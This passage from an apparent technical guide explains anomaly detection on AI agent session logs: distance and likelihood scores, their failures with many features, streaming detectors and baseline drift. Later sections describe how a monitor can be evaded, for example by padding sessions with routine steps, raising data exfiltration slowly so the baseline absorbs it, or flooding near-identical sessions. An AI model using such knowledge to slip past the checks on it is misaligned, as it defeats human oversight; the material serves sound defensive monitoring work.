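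Sequence likelihood shows where in the log an unusual event occurred, because every event has its own term in the sum. Du and colleagues also build a diagram of each task's normal workflow. In their example, a cloud system is deleting a virtual machine. The model predicts a message that files are being deleted, but an error message appears instead. The diagram places the error after the machine is destroyed and before its files are deleted, so an engineer can see that the clean-up failed.

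Scores based on embeddings are harder to trace because no single number in an embedding has a meaning a reviewer could use. The program can still show the closest ordinary passages, or delete parts of the text one at a time and recompute the score to find which part raised it.

A program can explain any detector's score in the same way by replacing one feature at a time with its typical value and checking how the score changes, but this can mislead when the anomaly is a combination of features. In the session with many tool calls and few tokens, replacing either feature with its average cuts the Mahalanobis distance from 8.9 to 4.6. A list of single features would rank the two equally and omit the reason for the score, which is that they normally rise together but did not in this session. A reviewer would learn more from seeing both values and a plot of how the two features usually relate.

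## Why these scores fail on records with many features

The example sessions with 1 to 10 tool calls had a single feature. A team that logs counts, timings and tool names may have a hundred features per session, and a text embedding commonly has 768 numbers or more. Adding features often makes strange sessions harder to find, even though it gives more information about each session. Likelihood scores have further problems, some of which arise even with one feature.

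### Distances become nearly equal

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that, for a broad class of data, distances between records become almost equal as the number of features grows. Let *D* be the distance from the scored record to a random baseline record, and *d* the number of features. The main condition is that, for some positive constant *p*,

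variance of (*D*^*p* / E[*D*^*p*]) → 0 as *d* → ∞

If so, then for every ε > 0,

P(*D*max ≤ (1 + ε) *D*min) → 1

where *D*max and *D*min are the distances to the farthest and nearest baseline records. In the limit, the farthest record is hardly any farther away than the nearest. The proof also assumes a fixed number of baseline records, all independent draws from one distribution, and a scored record that doesn't depend on them.

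Independent features with identical distributions meet the condition. So does an example in which every feature is correlated with every other and each new one varies more than the last. Features that are all copies of one another don't meet it, and neither do records that lie on a plane, however many features describe them.

A limit doesn't show how many features are too many, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million records. With one evenly distributed feature, the farthest record was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten features it was roughly ten times as far away, and with 20 it was only four times as far.

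Suppose each session has *d* independent features, each following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the anomaly score is the session's squared distance from the mean. Across ordinary sessions, the score averages *d*, with a standard deviation of √(2*d*). If a session is 5 standard deviations off in one feature, which happens by chance about once in 1.7 million sessions for a given feature, that feature adds 25 to the score instead of the average 1. The session's score is then, on average, 24/√(2*d*) standard deviations above the mean score.

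| Features | Standard deviations above the average score | Ordinary sessions that score higher, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 185 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 52,000 |
| 768 | 0.6 | 270,000 |

The last column assumes that the session's other features add their average amount. Reviewers who read 200 sessions a day would just reach this one when records have ten features, and would miss it when they have 20. The session is equally odd in every row, but each added feature contributes random variation, which eventually hides the one feature that matters.

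### Irrelevant features do most of the damage

*Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012) responds that concentration is not in itself the main problem. In its experiment, the researchers placed an outlier 2 standard deviations from the mean in every feature among 100,000 normally distributed records, and varied the number of features up to 1,000. The outlier stood out more as they added features, because each one supplied more evidence. The formula for squared distance gives the same result. It puts such a record 3 standard deviations above the average score with two features and 59 above it with 768.

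They then fixed the total at 100 features and varied how many showed the anomaly, giving the rest ordinary random values. They concluded that irrelevant features can mask an outlier. If the score is squared distance from the mean, a record that is 2 standard deviations off in 40 of the 100 features scores 8.5 standard deviations above the average score, but one that is off by the same amount in only five features scores 1.1 above it.

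A long list of features therefore makes some kinds of session stand out more and others less. A harmless session in a language that few users speak probably shifts many numbers in an embedding at once, so it would rank high. An agent that uploads one file to the wrong address might change only a single count, so its session could rank low.

This could explain why neighbour distances still work on some text data. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) found that simple detectors did as well as neural ones on embeddings of up to 4,096 numbers. The anomalies in its tests were mostly whole classes of text, such as spam or an unfamiliar topic, which a good embedding would separate from normal text in many of its numbers.

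The number of features also overstates the problem when features overlap. von Brünken and Zimek note that concentration depends less on the number of features than on intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways the records vary. If the 768 numbers of an embedding were all mixtures of 20 underlying quantities, the table's row for 20 features would be the better guide. But even in that row, the odd session falls outside the 200 places.

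Zimek and colleagues point out that concentration can make scores almost identical, so that a threshold is nearly impossible to choose, while their order remains reasonable. This is another reason for a team that can review only a fixed number of logs to take the top 200 rather than set a threshold.

### A few records become everyone's neighbour

Detectors that look up neighbours also have a problem called hubness. A hub is a record that appears among the nearest neighbours of very many others. An antihub appears in few neighbour lists or none.

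A record near the centre of the data becomes a hub because it is closer to the other records than they are to one another. With 768 standard normal features, two ordinary sessions are typically about 39 apart, and even the closest of a million others is about 35 from a given session. A session with exactly average values would be only about 28 from a typical session, so it would be the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them. With two features, it would be the nearest neighbour only of the sessions around it.

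*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives the same explanation and warns that a hub may not be close to its neighbours in any meaningful sense. Adding a little noise is also likely to change which records are nearest. This could affect LOF more than plain neighbour distance, because LOF depends on which records the neighbours are as well as how far away they are.

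Antihubs probably cause review teams more trouble than hubs do. Zimek and colleagues observe that an antihub may be far enough from most other records to count as a distance outlier without being unusual. *GICDM* (2026) measured hubness in image embeddings. In the least affected case, 10% of images never appeared among any other image's five nearest neighbours, and the top 1% appeared more than four times as often as average. If text embeddings of a million sessions behaved similarly, 100,000 sessions would be antihubs. Most of them might score only slightly high, but 0.2% of them could fill all 200 places on the review list.

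Researchers disagree about how general hubness is. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes it as a generic result of high-dimensional geometry, not tied to any particular distribution. Zimek and colleagues cite work showing that it can be absent from data with many features and present in data with few. Text embeddings are likely candidates for hubness. According to *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026), embeddings from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, crowd into narrow regions of the space. A team can check for hubness by counting how often each baseline record appears in a neighbour list.

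One remedy is to spread the embeddings more evenly around their centre. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) notes that such methods often need a specialised network, training objective or embedding set-up, which limits where people can use them.

### The most probable records are not typical ones

A likelihood score rates improbable records as anomalous and the most probable record as the most normal. With many features, hardly any real record resembles the most probable one. For example, with 768 standard normal features, the density is highest at the mean, but ordinary sessions lie about √768, or 28, away from it. A session exactly at the mean would get the lowest anomaly score, even though ordinary traffic would never produce one.

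Sequences of events have the same problem. Suppose that at every step an agent has a 90% chance of doing the expected thing and a 10% chance of doing one alternative. In 100 steps, it will take the alternative about ten times, which gives a negative log-likelihood of about 32.5. The most probable single session has no alternative steps and scores 10.5. Only about 27 sessions in a million would look like that by chance, so one that does might be a script replaying fixed commands, but ranking sessions by negative log-likelihood would put it last in line for review.

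Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe a typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed for this reason. For a single record, it compares the negative log-likelihood with its average, *H*:

score(*x*) = |−log *p*(*x*) − *H*|

The session without alternative steps now scores 22, the same as a session with 20 of them. But reviewers also receive records that are merely blander than average.

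Nalisnick and colleagues had good reason to look for a replacement. In the late 2010s, they and other groups tested deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn a probability distribution from examples. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the kind of photographs they were trained on. This result doesn't provide a failure rate for language models on logs, because it concerned older image models, but it did show that a well-trained density model can rank unfamiliar data as more normal than the kind of data it was trained on.

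Researchers proposed several explanations, including the gap between typical and most probable records and poor density estimates by the models. A paper from about the same time as Le Lan and Dinh's supported the second explanation, assuming that no image could come from both the ordinary and the foreign distribution. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that assumption, because even slight random noise on the pixels makes every image possible under both. They argue that density scores can fail even when the model's density is exactly right.

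### A change of scale can reverse the ranking

Density measures how much probability lies in each unit of space, so stretching or squeezing the space changes it. If a team replaces a feature *x* with *f*(*x*), where *f* is invertible, the new density is

*p*new(*f*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

With several features, the derivative becomes the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much *f* stretches the volume around *x*.

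Suppose the megabytes that a session sends follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the density is e^(−*x*). Session A sends 0.01 MB and session B sends 3 MB. Their densities are 0.99 and 0.05, so B ranks as more anomalous. If the team takes logarithms first, the density of the logarithm is *x*e^(−*x*), which gives 0.0099 for A and 0.149 for B. The ranking reverses, even though taking logarithms loses no information and the density is exact in both cases.

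If the team instead converts the feature to percentiles, every value has the same density and the score can't rank the records. Le Lan and Dinh show that a similar conversion exists for any number of features. They also prove that transforming just one feature can give every record any chosen positive density, within mild technical limits. Even if the overall distribution has to stay the same, such as a standard normal in two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of an ordinary record and an outlier.

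One example in the paper is an image of near-black pixels with a few white ones. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a density score flags a shade of dark grey instead. The white pixels all have nearly the same colour values, while the more numerous near-black ones spread over 1,000 times as much volume, so the two groups have the same density. A log could contain the same pattern if a handful of scam sessions were almost identical and the many honest ones varied widely.

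The proofs apply to continuous features. Relabeling discrete events, such as log templates, doesn't change their probabilities, but dividing them into different categories does. If web searches make up 20% of events, each search adds 1.6 to a session's score. Splitting the search template into 20 equally common kinds raises that to 4.6, even though the agent did nothing different.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that an ideal detector's output shouldn't change under an invertible change of features. A team could reject that assumption. It may have chosen an embedding because similar texts lie close together in it, so distances there carry information that distances in a scrambled version would not. Le Lan and Dinh also acknowledge that people rarely design features to confuse a detector. Their result is consistent with density scores working well on carefully chosen features, but it means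 that the choice of features is an assumption about which sessions are strange, and a better density model can't replace that assumption.

Scores that use only the order of values avoid part of the problem. ECOD, for example, gives the same ranking whether or not the team takes logarithms of the features, but it assumes that anomalies lie at the extremes of single features.

### Long sessions score high because they are long

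A summed negative log-likelihood grows with every event, so it can end up measuring little except length. Suppose that an ordinary event adds 0.7 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that sessions average 100 events with a standard deviation of 100. If events are independent of one another and of session length, the variance of the total has two parts:

variance = 100 × 0.8² + 0.7² × 100² = 64 + 4,900

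Session length accounts for nearly 99% of the variation in these scores. The three-step theft from the earlier example scored 10.1. Fifteen ordinary events add the same amount to a session's score, so the 200 highest-scoring sessions would be more or less the 200 longest.

When a session's total score is divided by its number of events, a theft in a long session barely changes the average. Averages over few events also vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for sessions of four events and 0.04 for sessions of 400. The top of a list ranked by average would therefore be mostly very short sessions that contain one unusual step.

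A fairer correction compares each session with others of the same length *n*:

score = (total − 0.7*n*) / (0.8√*n*)

The theft adds about 8 more to the session's score than three ordinary events would. In a session of ten events, that is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for that length. In a session of 303 events it is only 0.6, because the ordinary variation of so many events adds up. One odd feature among 768 gives an equally weak signal for the same reason. Correcting for length also requires enough baseline sessions of every length to estimate the mean and spread, and an attacker can still hide a theft by padding the session with routine steps.

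Padding has less effect when a session is scored by its most anomalous short run of events, but longer sessions have more runs and so more chances of a high score. A team that corrects for length should probably keep it as a separate feature, because it can be a warning sign, as when an agent keeps working for hours after it should have stopped.

### Reducing the number of features

Removing irrelevant features is the most direct remedy. If a team cut the 768 features in the first example to ten, including the relevant one, the odd session would rise from about 270,000th place to about 186th. Feature selection takes almost no computation, but the team has to know in advance which features matter, and the scores will miss any harm that shows only in a discarded feature. Zimek and colleagues add that different outliers may need different features, so no single short list suits all of them.

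Scoring each session by its single most extreme feature avoids that choice. With 768 independent, normally distributed features, about 440 ordinary sessions in a million would have at least one value more than 5 standard deviations from the mean. That is far fewer than 270,000 but still more than twice the review budget. Zimek and colleagues calculate that, at a looser limit of 3 standard deviations, only 6.7% of records with 1,000 such features would have no extreme values. The method also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

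Subspace search looks for unusual combinations by scoring records on many small sets of features, called subspaces. With *d* features there are 2^*d* possible sets, which is about a million for 20 features and about 10^30 for 100. With 768 features, there are 294,528 pairs alone. If checking each pair wrongly flagged only one ordinary session in a million, a system with a million sessions a day would produce about 295,000 false flags a day. Zimek and colleagues call this data-snooping bias, since almost any record looks like an outlier in some subspace if a program tries enough of them. They recommend choosing a few subspaces without looking at the record being tested. HiCS, one of the methods they review, selects sets of correlated features and adds up LOF scores across them. They criticise this sum because scores from sets of different sizes aren't on the same scale.

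Feature bagging is a variant that needs no search and so takes less computation. It runs a detector on several random sets of features and combines the results. But a random set of ten out of 768 features has only a 1.3% chance of including the one that matters, and averaging over all the sets would dilute the result from any set that did include it.

Random projection replaces the features with a smaller number of random mixtures of them. A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that distances change only slightly if there are enough mixtures, and the number needed depends on the number of records and the acceptable error. The method saves computation, but because it preserves distances, distances that were nearly equal stay nearly equal. With 768 features, the odd session's squared distance from the mean is only 3% above average, so a 10% error could easily hide it. By a common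 version of the guarantee, keeping the squared distances between a million records within 10% requires about 11,800 mixtures, far more than the original 768 features. In practice people use fewer and accept larger errors.

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes its mixtures from the data and keeps the directions in which records vary most. It works well if ordinary variation is confined to a few directions, but an anomaly may lie in a direction that PCA discards. For example, one session was 2 standard deviations above average on tool calls and 2 below on output tokens, two features that normally rise together. Reducing them to one component keeps only their shared rise and fall, on which this session is exactly average. Zimek and colleagues expect this kind of reduction to fail when each outlier is unusual in only a few features. A detector can instead score the reconstruction error,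 which measures what PCA discards and is large for this session, but this score is weak at detecting a session that is extreme along the directions PCA keeps.

Angle-based outlier detection keeps all the features and replaces distances with angles. Most other records lie in similar directions from an outlier, but they surround an ordinary record. Zimek and colleagues describe angles as more stable than distances. The exact method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of records, or about 10^18 steps for a million sessions, but faster approximations exist.

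### Comparing with a background model

For likelihood scores, Le Lan and Dinh consider density ratios more promising. A second model, the background, describes where anomalies might come from, and the score compares the two:

score(*x*) = log *p*background(*x*) − log *p*baseline(*x*)

Changing the scale divides the background and baseline densities by the same factor, so the ratio of background to baseline stays the same. If the background for megabytes sent is an exponential distribution with a mean of 3, this ratio is 0.34 for session A and 2.5 for session B, with or without logarithms, so B is the stranger session.

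The ratio can also reduce the effects of length and of harmless oddities. If a team trains the baseline model on one customer's sessions and the background model on everybody's, a long random file name is improbable under both models, so it adds little to the score. Routine steps that both models predict equally well also add little. The three theft steps have probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.02 for this customer. If their probabilities across all customers were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, they would add 4.6 to the score.

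The main drawback of a ratio score is that the team has to guess what anomalies look like. A plain density score also relies on a guess, since it is equivalent to a ratio with an even background, but nobody has to state it. Other possible backgrounds include a noisy copy of the baseline and the output of a file compressor. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance if nothing is specified about the outliers. A ratio also requires training and running a second model, and it can miss an entirely new kind of misuse, because a session scores close to zero when both models give it equally low probability.

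## Scoring logs as they arrive while normal behaviour changes

The detectors described so far compare sessions with a baseline collected in advance. People's ordinary use of an assistant changes, so a baseline collected in March may be a poor guide by June. Streaming detectors update the baseline as records arrive. *Online Isolation Forest* describes their limits: the stream may never end, memory is small, and the program reads each record once because it can't store them all.

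*In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes streaming detectors from online ones. An online detector learns from an initial batch of records, then scores each new one without updating itself. A streaming detector can update itself after each score, which lets it adjust to new behaviour but can also teach it to treat misuse as normal.

A team that needs only one review list a day could refit an ordinary detector on the stored logs every night instead of using a streaming method. Streaming methods are worth using when the logs are too large to reread or when reviewers need scores within minutes.

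### Half-space trees

Tan, Ting and Liu's *Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data* describes a detector that works mostly by counting. Before any data arrive, the program rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and builds 25 trees. In each tree, it picks a feature at random and cuts its range in half, then does the same to each half, down to 15 levels. The trees start from slightly different random ranges, so they cut in different places, and the cuts stay fixed once the trees are built.

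Each box that the cuts create has two counters. The first holds the number of records that fell in the box during the last complete block of the stream, called the reference window, and the program uses this count for scoring. The second counts records in the block now arriving. When that block is full, the program copies the second count over the first and resets the second to zero.

To score a session, the program follows it down each tree until it reaches either the bottom or a box with few reference records (by default, at most a tenth of the window).

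score(*x*) = Σ *r* × 2^*k*, summed over the trees

*r* is the number of reference records in that last box, and *k* is the box's depth. The factor 2^*k* corrects for the size of the box, which halves at every level. If 250 reference records were spread evenly, the product would be 250 at any depth. A session that ends at depth 5 in a box with 20 records gets a score of 640 from that tree, and one that ends at depth 2 in a box with a single record gets 4. Lower scores mean more unusual sessions, so a program that feeds a review queue has to put the lowest scores first.

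Scoring takes at most 25 × 15 = 375 comparisons, and memory use stays constant however long the stream runs, but somebody must know the features and their ranges in advance. If an operator gives an agent a new tool, no tree has a cut for it, and sessions that use the tool may score as if they hadn't.

Tan and colleagues tested the updates by joining records of email traffic to records of web traffic. The AUC, the chance that a random anomaly outranks a random normal record, was 0.387 when the counts never changed after the first window, which is worse than chance. With regular updates it was 0.996. Few AI services will see traffic change that completely, and the updates made no difference on two data sets with little or no change.

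### Robust random cut forest

*Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection On Streams* (Guha, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) keeps the random cuts of isolation forest but changes how the feature to cut is picked. Instead of giving every feature the same chance, as isolation forest does, a random cut forest gives each feature a chance proportional to its range in the sample, then cuts at a random point within that range.

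One example has two clusters of 1,000 records at opposite ends of one feature and ten strays halfway between them. Another 29 features contain only slight noise. Isolation forest makes the first cut on the useful feature one time in 30. The new method, which weights cuts by range, does so roughly 80% of the time. In ten runs of isolation forest, between 48 and 430 records scored at least as high as the highest-scoring stray. The new method usually placed all ten strays in the top 20.

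Unlike isolation forest, this method is sensitive to units, so a team has to rescale its features first. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't know the right scale.

The weighted cuts also let the program delete a record cleanly. The program removes the record's branch and joins the neighbouring branch to the level above. Guha and colleagues prove that the resulting tree has the same probability as if the record had never been in the sample. This isn't true of trees built with isolation forest's cuts. The program can therefore keep a current sample of the stream in each tree, adding new records and deleting old ones without rebuilding the trees.

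A record's score is its displacement, which is how much deeper in total the other records sit in the tree because this one is there. On average, it equals the number of records on the other side of the cut that isolates the record. Among the five sessions with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 tool calls, the session with 10 has a displacement of 3.3 and the session with 3 has a displacement of 1.2.

Plain displacement gives an anomaly a low score when the tree also holds a near-identical copy of it. If a tree holds 256 sessions and one is far from the rest, the first cut will probably isolate it from the other 255, so its displacement is about 255. If a near-identical copy replaces one of the ordinary sessions, the last cut separates only the two copies, so each scores 1. Guha and colleagues call this outlier masking. Their remedy, collusive displacement, considers removing groups of sessions that include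 the record, divides each group's displacement by the group's size, and keeps the highest result. Each session in the pair then scores 254/2 = 127. The score falls to about 25 (246/10) for a group of ten and 5.7 for a group of 38, so small groups still stand out but become harder to distinguish from ordinary sessions as they grow.

### xStream and LODA

*xStream* (Manzoor, Lamba and Akoglu, 2018) handles features that were unknown when the detector started. The program replaces each session's features with perhaps 100 random mixtures of them. It computes each feature's weights from the feature's name with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but random-looking number, so it doesn't have to draw the weights in advance. In each mixture, a feature's weight has a one-in-six chance of being positive, a one-in-six chance of being negative, and a two-in-three chance of being zero.

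When an agent first uses a tool called "edit_video", the program gets the tool's weights from its name. Three calls to the tool raise or lower about 33 of the 100 mixtures by 0.52 each. The program can update the mixtures during the session because each new event only adds to the existing totals. A session's score can therefore rise before the agent has finished, which helps when sessions last for hours.

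The program then counts records in boxes, much as half-space trees do. It makes the boxes with chains of cuts. At each level of a chain, it picks one mixture and divides it into bins, using narrower bins each time it picks the same mixture again.

score(*x*) = average over chains of the smallest value of 2^*l* × count at level *l*

Low scores again mean unusual. Taking the smallest value scores each record at the scale where it looks rarest. For example, in a window of 1,000,000 records, 50 near-identical scam sessions might be the only records in their box at every level from 3 to 12. They look fairly common at level 12, where the value is 50 × 4,096 = 204,800, but at level 3 it is only 50 × 8 = 400.

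Manzoor and colleagues estimate that 100 chains and 100,000 sessions in progress would need 160 MB. The counts are approximate because several boxes can share an entry in the table of counts, which makes some rare boxes look fuller than they are. When the cache of running sessions is full, the program drops the session that has gone longest without an update. If the agent in that session resumes work, its totals restart from zero.

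LODA is a simpler related method that builds histograms on random mixtures of the features. *MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes LODA's score as the average negative log-likelihood across the histograms. LODA can be made into a streaming method in the same way as half-space trees, by keeping one set of counts for scoring and another for the arriving block.

### MemStream

Bhatia and colleagues' own detector updates its baseline only with records that it judges normal. It begins with a small set of normal data, which it uses to train an autoencoder, a neural network that converts each record into a list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. The program stores these lists for the training records in a memory of fixed size. It then handles each new record in four steps:

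1. It converts the record with the same network.
2. It finds the *K* nearest entries in memory and measures the distance *R* to each.
3. It computes a weighted average of those distances, which is the anomaly score.
4. If the score is below a threshold β, it adds the record to memory and deletes the oldest entry.

score = Σ γ^(*i*−1) *R*ᵢ / Σ γ^(*i*−1)

Only the nearest entry counts when γ is 0, and all *K* count equally when γ is 1. On a well-known network intrusion dataset, deleting the oldest entry gave an AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.946 for deleting a random entry and 0.938 for never updating the memory.

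The network doesn't change when the memory does, so it may convert new records badly after a long period of drift. Retraining it at intervals improved detection on a stream of more than a million records. Bhatia and colleagues searched over several values of the threshold β for each data set. A team with hardly any labelled harmful sessions would have trouble choosing β that way.

### How the detectors forget

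Parrino and colleagues sort the rules for keeping and discarding records into three groups. Half-space trees and xStream replace a whole window of records at once. Random cut forests usually use a sliding window, deleting the oldest record as each new one arrives. Other methods phase out old records gradually, for instance by giving a record less weight as it ages. Guha and colleagues' forest can also do this by drawing a sample that favours recent records. Parrino and colleagues put MemStream in the gradual group too, because it admits only some records and keeps them until newer ones replace them.

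Replacing the whole window at fixed intervals takes few computing resources, but the baseline is always somewhat out of date. With daily windows, a session at 23:59 is compared only with records from the day before, so a tool that an operator launches at 00:01 looks new all day. A sliding window includes the new tool within moments, but the program has to keep an ordered list of records so it can delete the oldest. Gradually reducing the weight of older records avoids the need for that list, but an old incident never completely leaves the baseline.

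The papers measure windows in records, so their default settings may suit an AI service badly. Tan and colleagues used a window of 250 records. At 1,000,000 sessions a day, 250 sessions arrive in 22 seconds, so the detector would retain nothing from a minute earlier. MemStream's larger memories for intrusion data held 2,048 records, or about three minutes of that traffic. To cover a week with 2,048 entries, a team would have to pass only about one session in 3,400 to the memory.

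A longer window isn't always better. Bhatia and colleagues argue that memory should be proportional to the spread of normal data divided by the speed of drift. If the average of *d* normally distributed features, each with standard deviation σ, moves by at least α per time step and never turns back, then records from the old and new distributions become clearly different after

τ > 2σ√(*d*(1 + ε)) / α

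steps, with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−*d*ε²/8). With 20 features, σ at 1, ε at 1 and a drift of 0.5 a day, that is about 25 days, with a probability of at least 84%. Anything older mainly helps old patterns pass as normal.

Their experiments gave mixed support. On one intrusion dataset, AUC peaked with a memory of 256 entries and fell to 0.811 at 1,024, but on another it rose almost steadily up to 16,384 entries, the largest memory they tried. Manzoor and colleagues also got mixed results. On a stream of about 20,000 web addresses a day, lengthening the window from one day to seven raised average precision, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.44 to 0.50, but on text messages, changing the window size had no consistent effect.

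### From a stream of scores to a daily queue

When a detector scores sessions all day, the team has to decide when to read them. The simplest rule is to wait until midnight and take the top 200. This list fits the budget exactly and contains the day's highest scores, but a session that ends just after midnight waits almost 24 hours. If sessions arrive evenly, the average wait before review begins is 12 hours.

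Selecting the eight strangest sessions every hour cuts the average wait to 30 minutes. But reviewers then skip the ninth-strangest session of a bad hour and read the eighth-strangest of a quiet one, even when the skipped session is stranger. If harmful sessions come in bursts, as they would when one person attacks for an hour, the shorter wait may not be worth the risk of missing some of them.

A threshold removes the wait, because a session joins the queue as soon as its score exceeds it. SPOT is a method that keeps adjusting such a threshold with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. The program takes a moderately high score *t*, such as one that 2% of sessions exceed, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. It then extends the curve to the rare share *q* that the team can afford to read:

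*z* = *t* + (σ/γ) × ((*q* *n*/*N*)^(−γ) − 1)

In this formula, *n* is the number of scores, *N* is the number above *t*, and σ and γ are the fitted scale and shape of the tail. Suppose there are 1,000,000 scores, 20,000 of them above *t*, and *q* is set to 0.0002 to select 200 sessions. A shape of 0.2 puts the threshold 7.6σ above *t*, while a shape of zero puts it 4.6σ above *t*. If the program fitted zero when the true shape was 0.2, the reviewers would get about 760 sessions instead of 200.

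A team with a million scores a day hardly needs the formula, since it could use yesterday's 200th-highest score as its threshold. Extrapolation is more useful for a single customer with 5,000 sessions a day, where the same share is one session and yesterday's top score is a poor predictor of today's. With either method, a sudden change in behaviour can push thousands of sessions over the threshold before it rises.

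As a compromise, the team could fill 150 review places at midnight and reserve 50 for sessions that can't wait, returning any unused places to the nightly list. An anomaly score doesn't measure urgency, so the reserved places need another condition, such as an upload to an outside address or the deletion of files.

| Rule | Average wait to join the queue | Sessions queued on a normal day | If 150,000 sessions suddenly score high |
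|---|---|---|---|
| Top 200 at midnight | 12 hours | 200 | 200, perhaps all of the new kind |
| Top 8 every hour | 30 minutes | 192 | 192, perhaps all of the new kind |
| Moving threshold | Almost none | About 200 | Up to 150,000 until the threshold rises |
| 150 at midnight, 50 urgent | Almost none if urgent, otherwise 12 hours | 200 | 200, with urgent places gone early |

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends separate queues, with performance anomalies sent to automated investigation, behavioural ones to human review, and security-relevant ones to immediate escalation. AWS argues that a single queue buries urgent cases among trivial ones, but gives no measurements. None of these rules helps with sessions still in progress unless the detector can score partial sessions, as xStream does.

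### Kinds of drift and their causes

Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*, distinguish abrupt, incremental and recurrent drift.

Sudden drift in an AI service often follows a decision by the company that runs it. A new model version may write longer replies or call tools in a different order. A single line added to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, can also change behaviour. For example, telling an agent to ask before it edits a file adds a step to every coding session. A new tool creates events that no past session contains.

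Gradual drift can come from the same decisions when a company releases an update to a few customers at a time. It can also come from outside the company, as new customers bring new kinds of work and existing users learn what the assistant does well and ask for more of it. Recurring drift follows the calendar, as with invoices at the end of the month or homework during school terms. A seven-day window no longer includes the last month-end when the next one arrives, so the same accounting sessions look unusual every month. Bhatia and colleagues note that the memory has to cover more than one full cycle to avoid this.

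The measuring tools can change too. If a team replaces its embedding model, it can't compare new embeddings with the old ones, even if user behaviour hasn't changed. The team has to embed the whole baseline again before it resumes scoring.

Formally, drift is a change in the joint distribution of records and their labels, here harmful or harmless. Parrino and colleagues point out that without labels a program can observe only the records, so researchers use a change in the records as a stand-in for drift. This misses cases in which the same record should get a different label, as when the targets of a hacking exercise are real instead of simulated. A drift detector that reads only the logged commands can't detect that change if the commands are identical.

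### An update that changes 15% of sessions

Suppose the company with 1,000,000 sessions a day releases an update, after which 15% of sessions use a new tool. One of the detector's features tracks use of this tool. There are still 20 harmful sessions a day, spread evenly through all the traffic.

A fixed baseline contains no sessions with the new tool, so the detector flags all 150,000 sessions that use it each day as anomalous. Reviewers can read only 200 sessions a day. If the new-tool sessions outrank all others, reviewers see one in 750 of them and none of the other 850,000. On average, three of the day's harmful sessions use the new tool, so reviewers find 3/750 = 0.004 harmful sessions a day, the same as they would find by auditing 200 sessions at random.

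An updating baseline lets the new sessions in. How quickly depends on the forgetting rule.

| Baseline | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seven-day window, replaced whole | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Seven-day sliding window | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15% | 15% |
| Gradual decay, weight halves every 3 days | 3.1% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 14.4% |

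The figures are the share of baseline sessions that use the new tool, assuming the update coincides with the start of a window. In the sliding window, for example, the first day contributes 150,000 such sessions out of 7,000,000.

A share of 2.1% is enough to make the new tool look normal, because the review list holds only 0.02% of sessions, and a pattern about 100 times more common than that doesn't belong on it. In a histogram score, the new tool adds log(1/0.021) = 3.8 after one day, whereas a value found in one session in 5,000 adds 8.5. The team therefore loses roughly one day's list with a sliding window that the program updates nightly, compared with a week's lists if the window is replaced whole.

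Some detectors recover more slowly. After one day, a random cut tree with 256 records from the sliding window would contain five or six new-tool sessions. If one cut separates them from the rest, each has a collusive displacement of 40 to 50. A lone strange session would still rank above them, but they could take review places from sessions that are only moderately odd. After seven days, the tree would contain about 38 of them, each with a displacement below 6.

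MemStream might never adapt to the new tool. If the new sessions score above β, they aren't added to memory, so later sessions like them also score above β. On the intrusion set where updates helped most, every threshold except the loosest gave an AUC of 0.938, the same as with no updates. A looser β would let sessions with the new tool into memory, but also many other high-scoring sessions.

Some harmless changes stay on the list under any rule. A customer whose 100 sessions a day resemble nobody else's makes up 0.01% of traffic in the first week and the same share a year later. If those sessions are far enough from all others, they can fill half of the list's 200 places every day.

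### When misuse becomes part of the baseline

Fast forgetting is a risky way to handle updates because the detector can't distinguish harmless new behaviour from harmful new behaviour. Both 150,000 sessions with a new tool and 1,000 copies of a new scam appear in the data as groups of records that resemble one another and nothing in the past.

A baseline that updates with recent behaviour is easiest to exploit through slow change. Suppose someone uses an agent to copy data out of a company, starting with 2 MB per session and increasing the amount by 5% a day. After 60 days each session sends 37 MB, almost 19 times as much, but each day's sessions are only about 40% larger than those a week earlier. Compared with a seven-day baseline for that account, the increase would look like the steady growth of a busy customer, and a shorter window would make each step look even smaller.

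Repeated misuse can start to look normal even when it happens quickly, because near-identical sessions are one another's nearest neighbours. If 1,000 copies of a scam arrive evenly through the day and the detector compares each session with its 20 nearest neighbours, new copies start to look normal within half an hour, whatever the length of the window.

Small random samples make masking less likely, as they do in isolation forest. After a week, the scam makes up 0.1% of the seven-day window, and about 77% of samples of 256 contain no copy of it. The large boxes near the top of an xStream chain can also make masking less likely, if no ordinary traffic falls in them.

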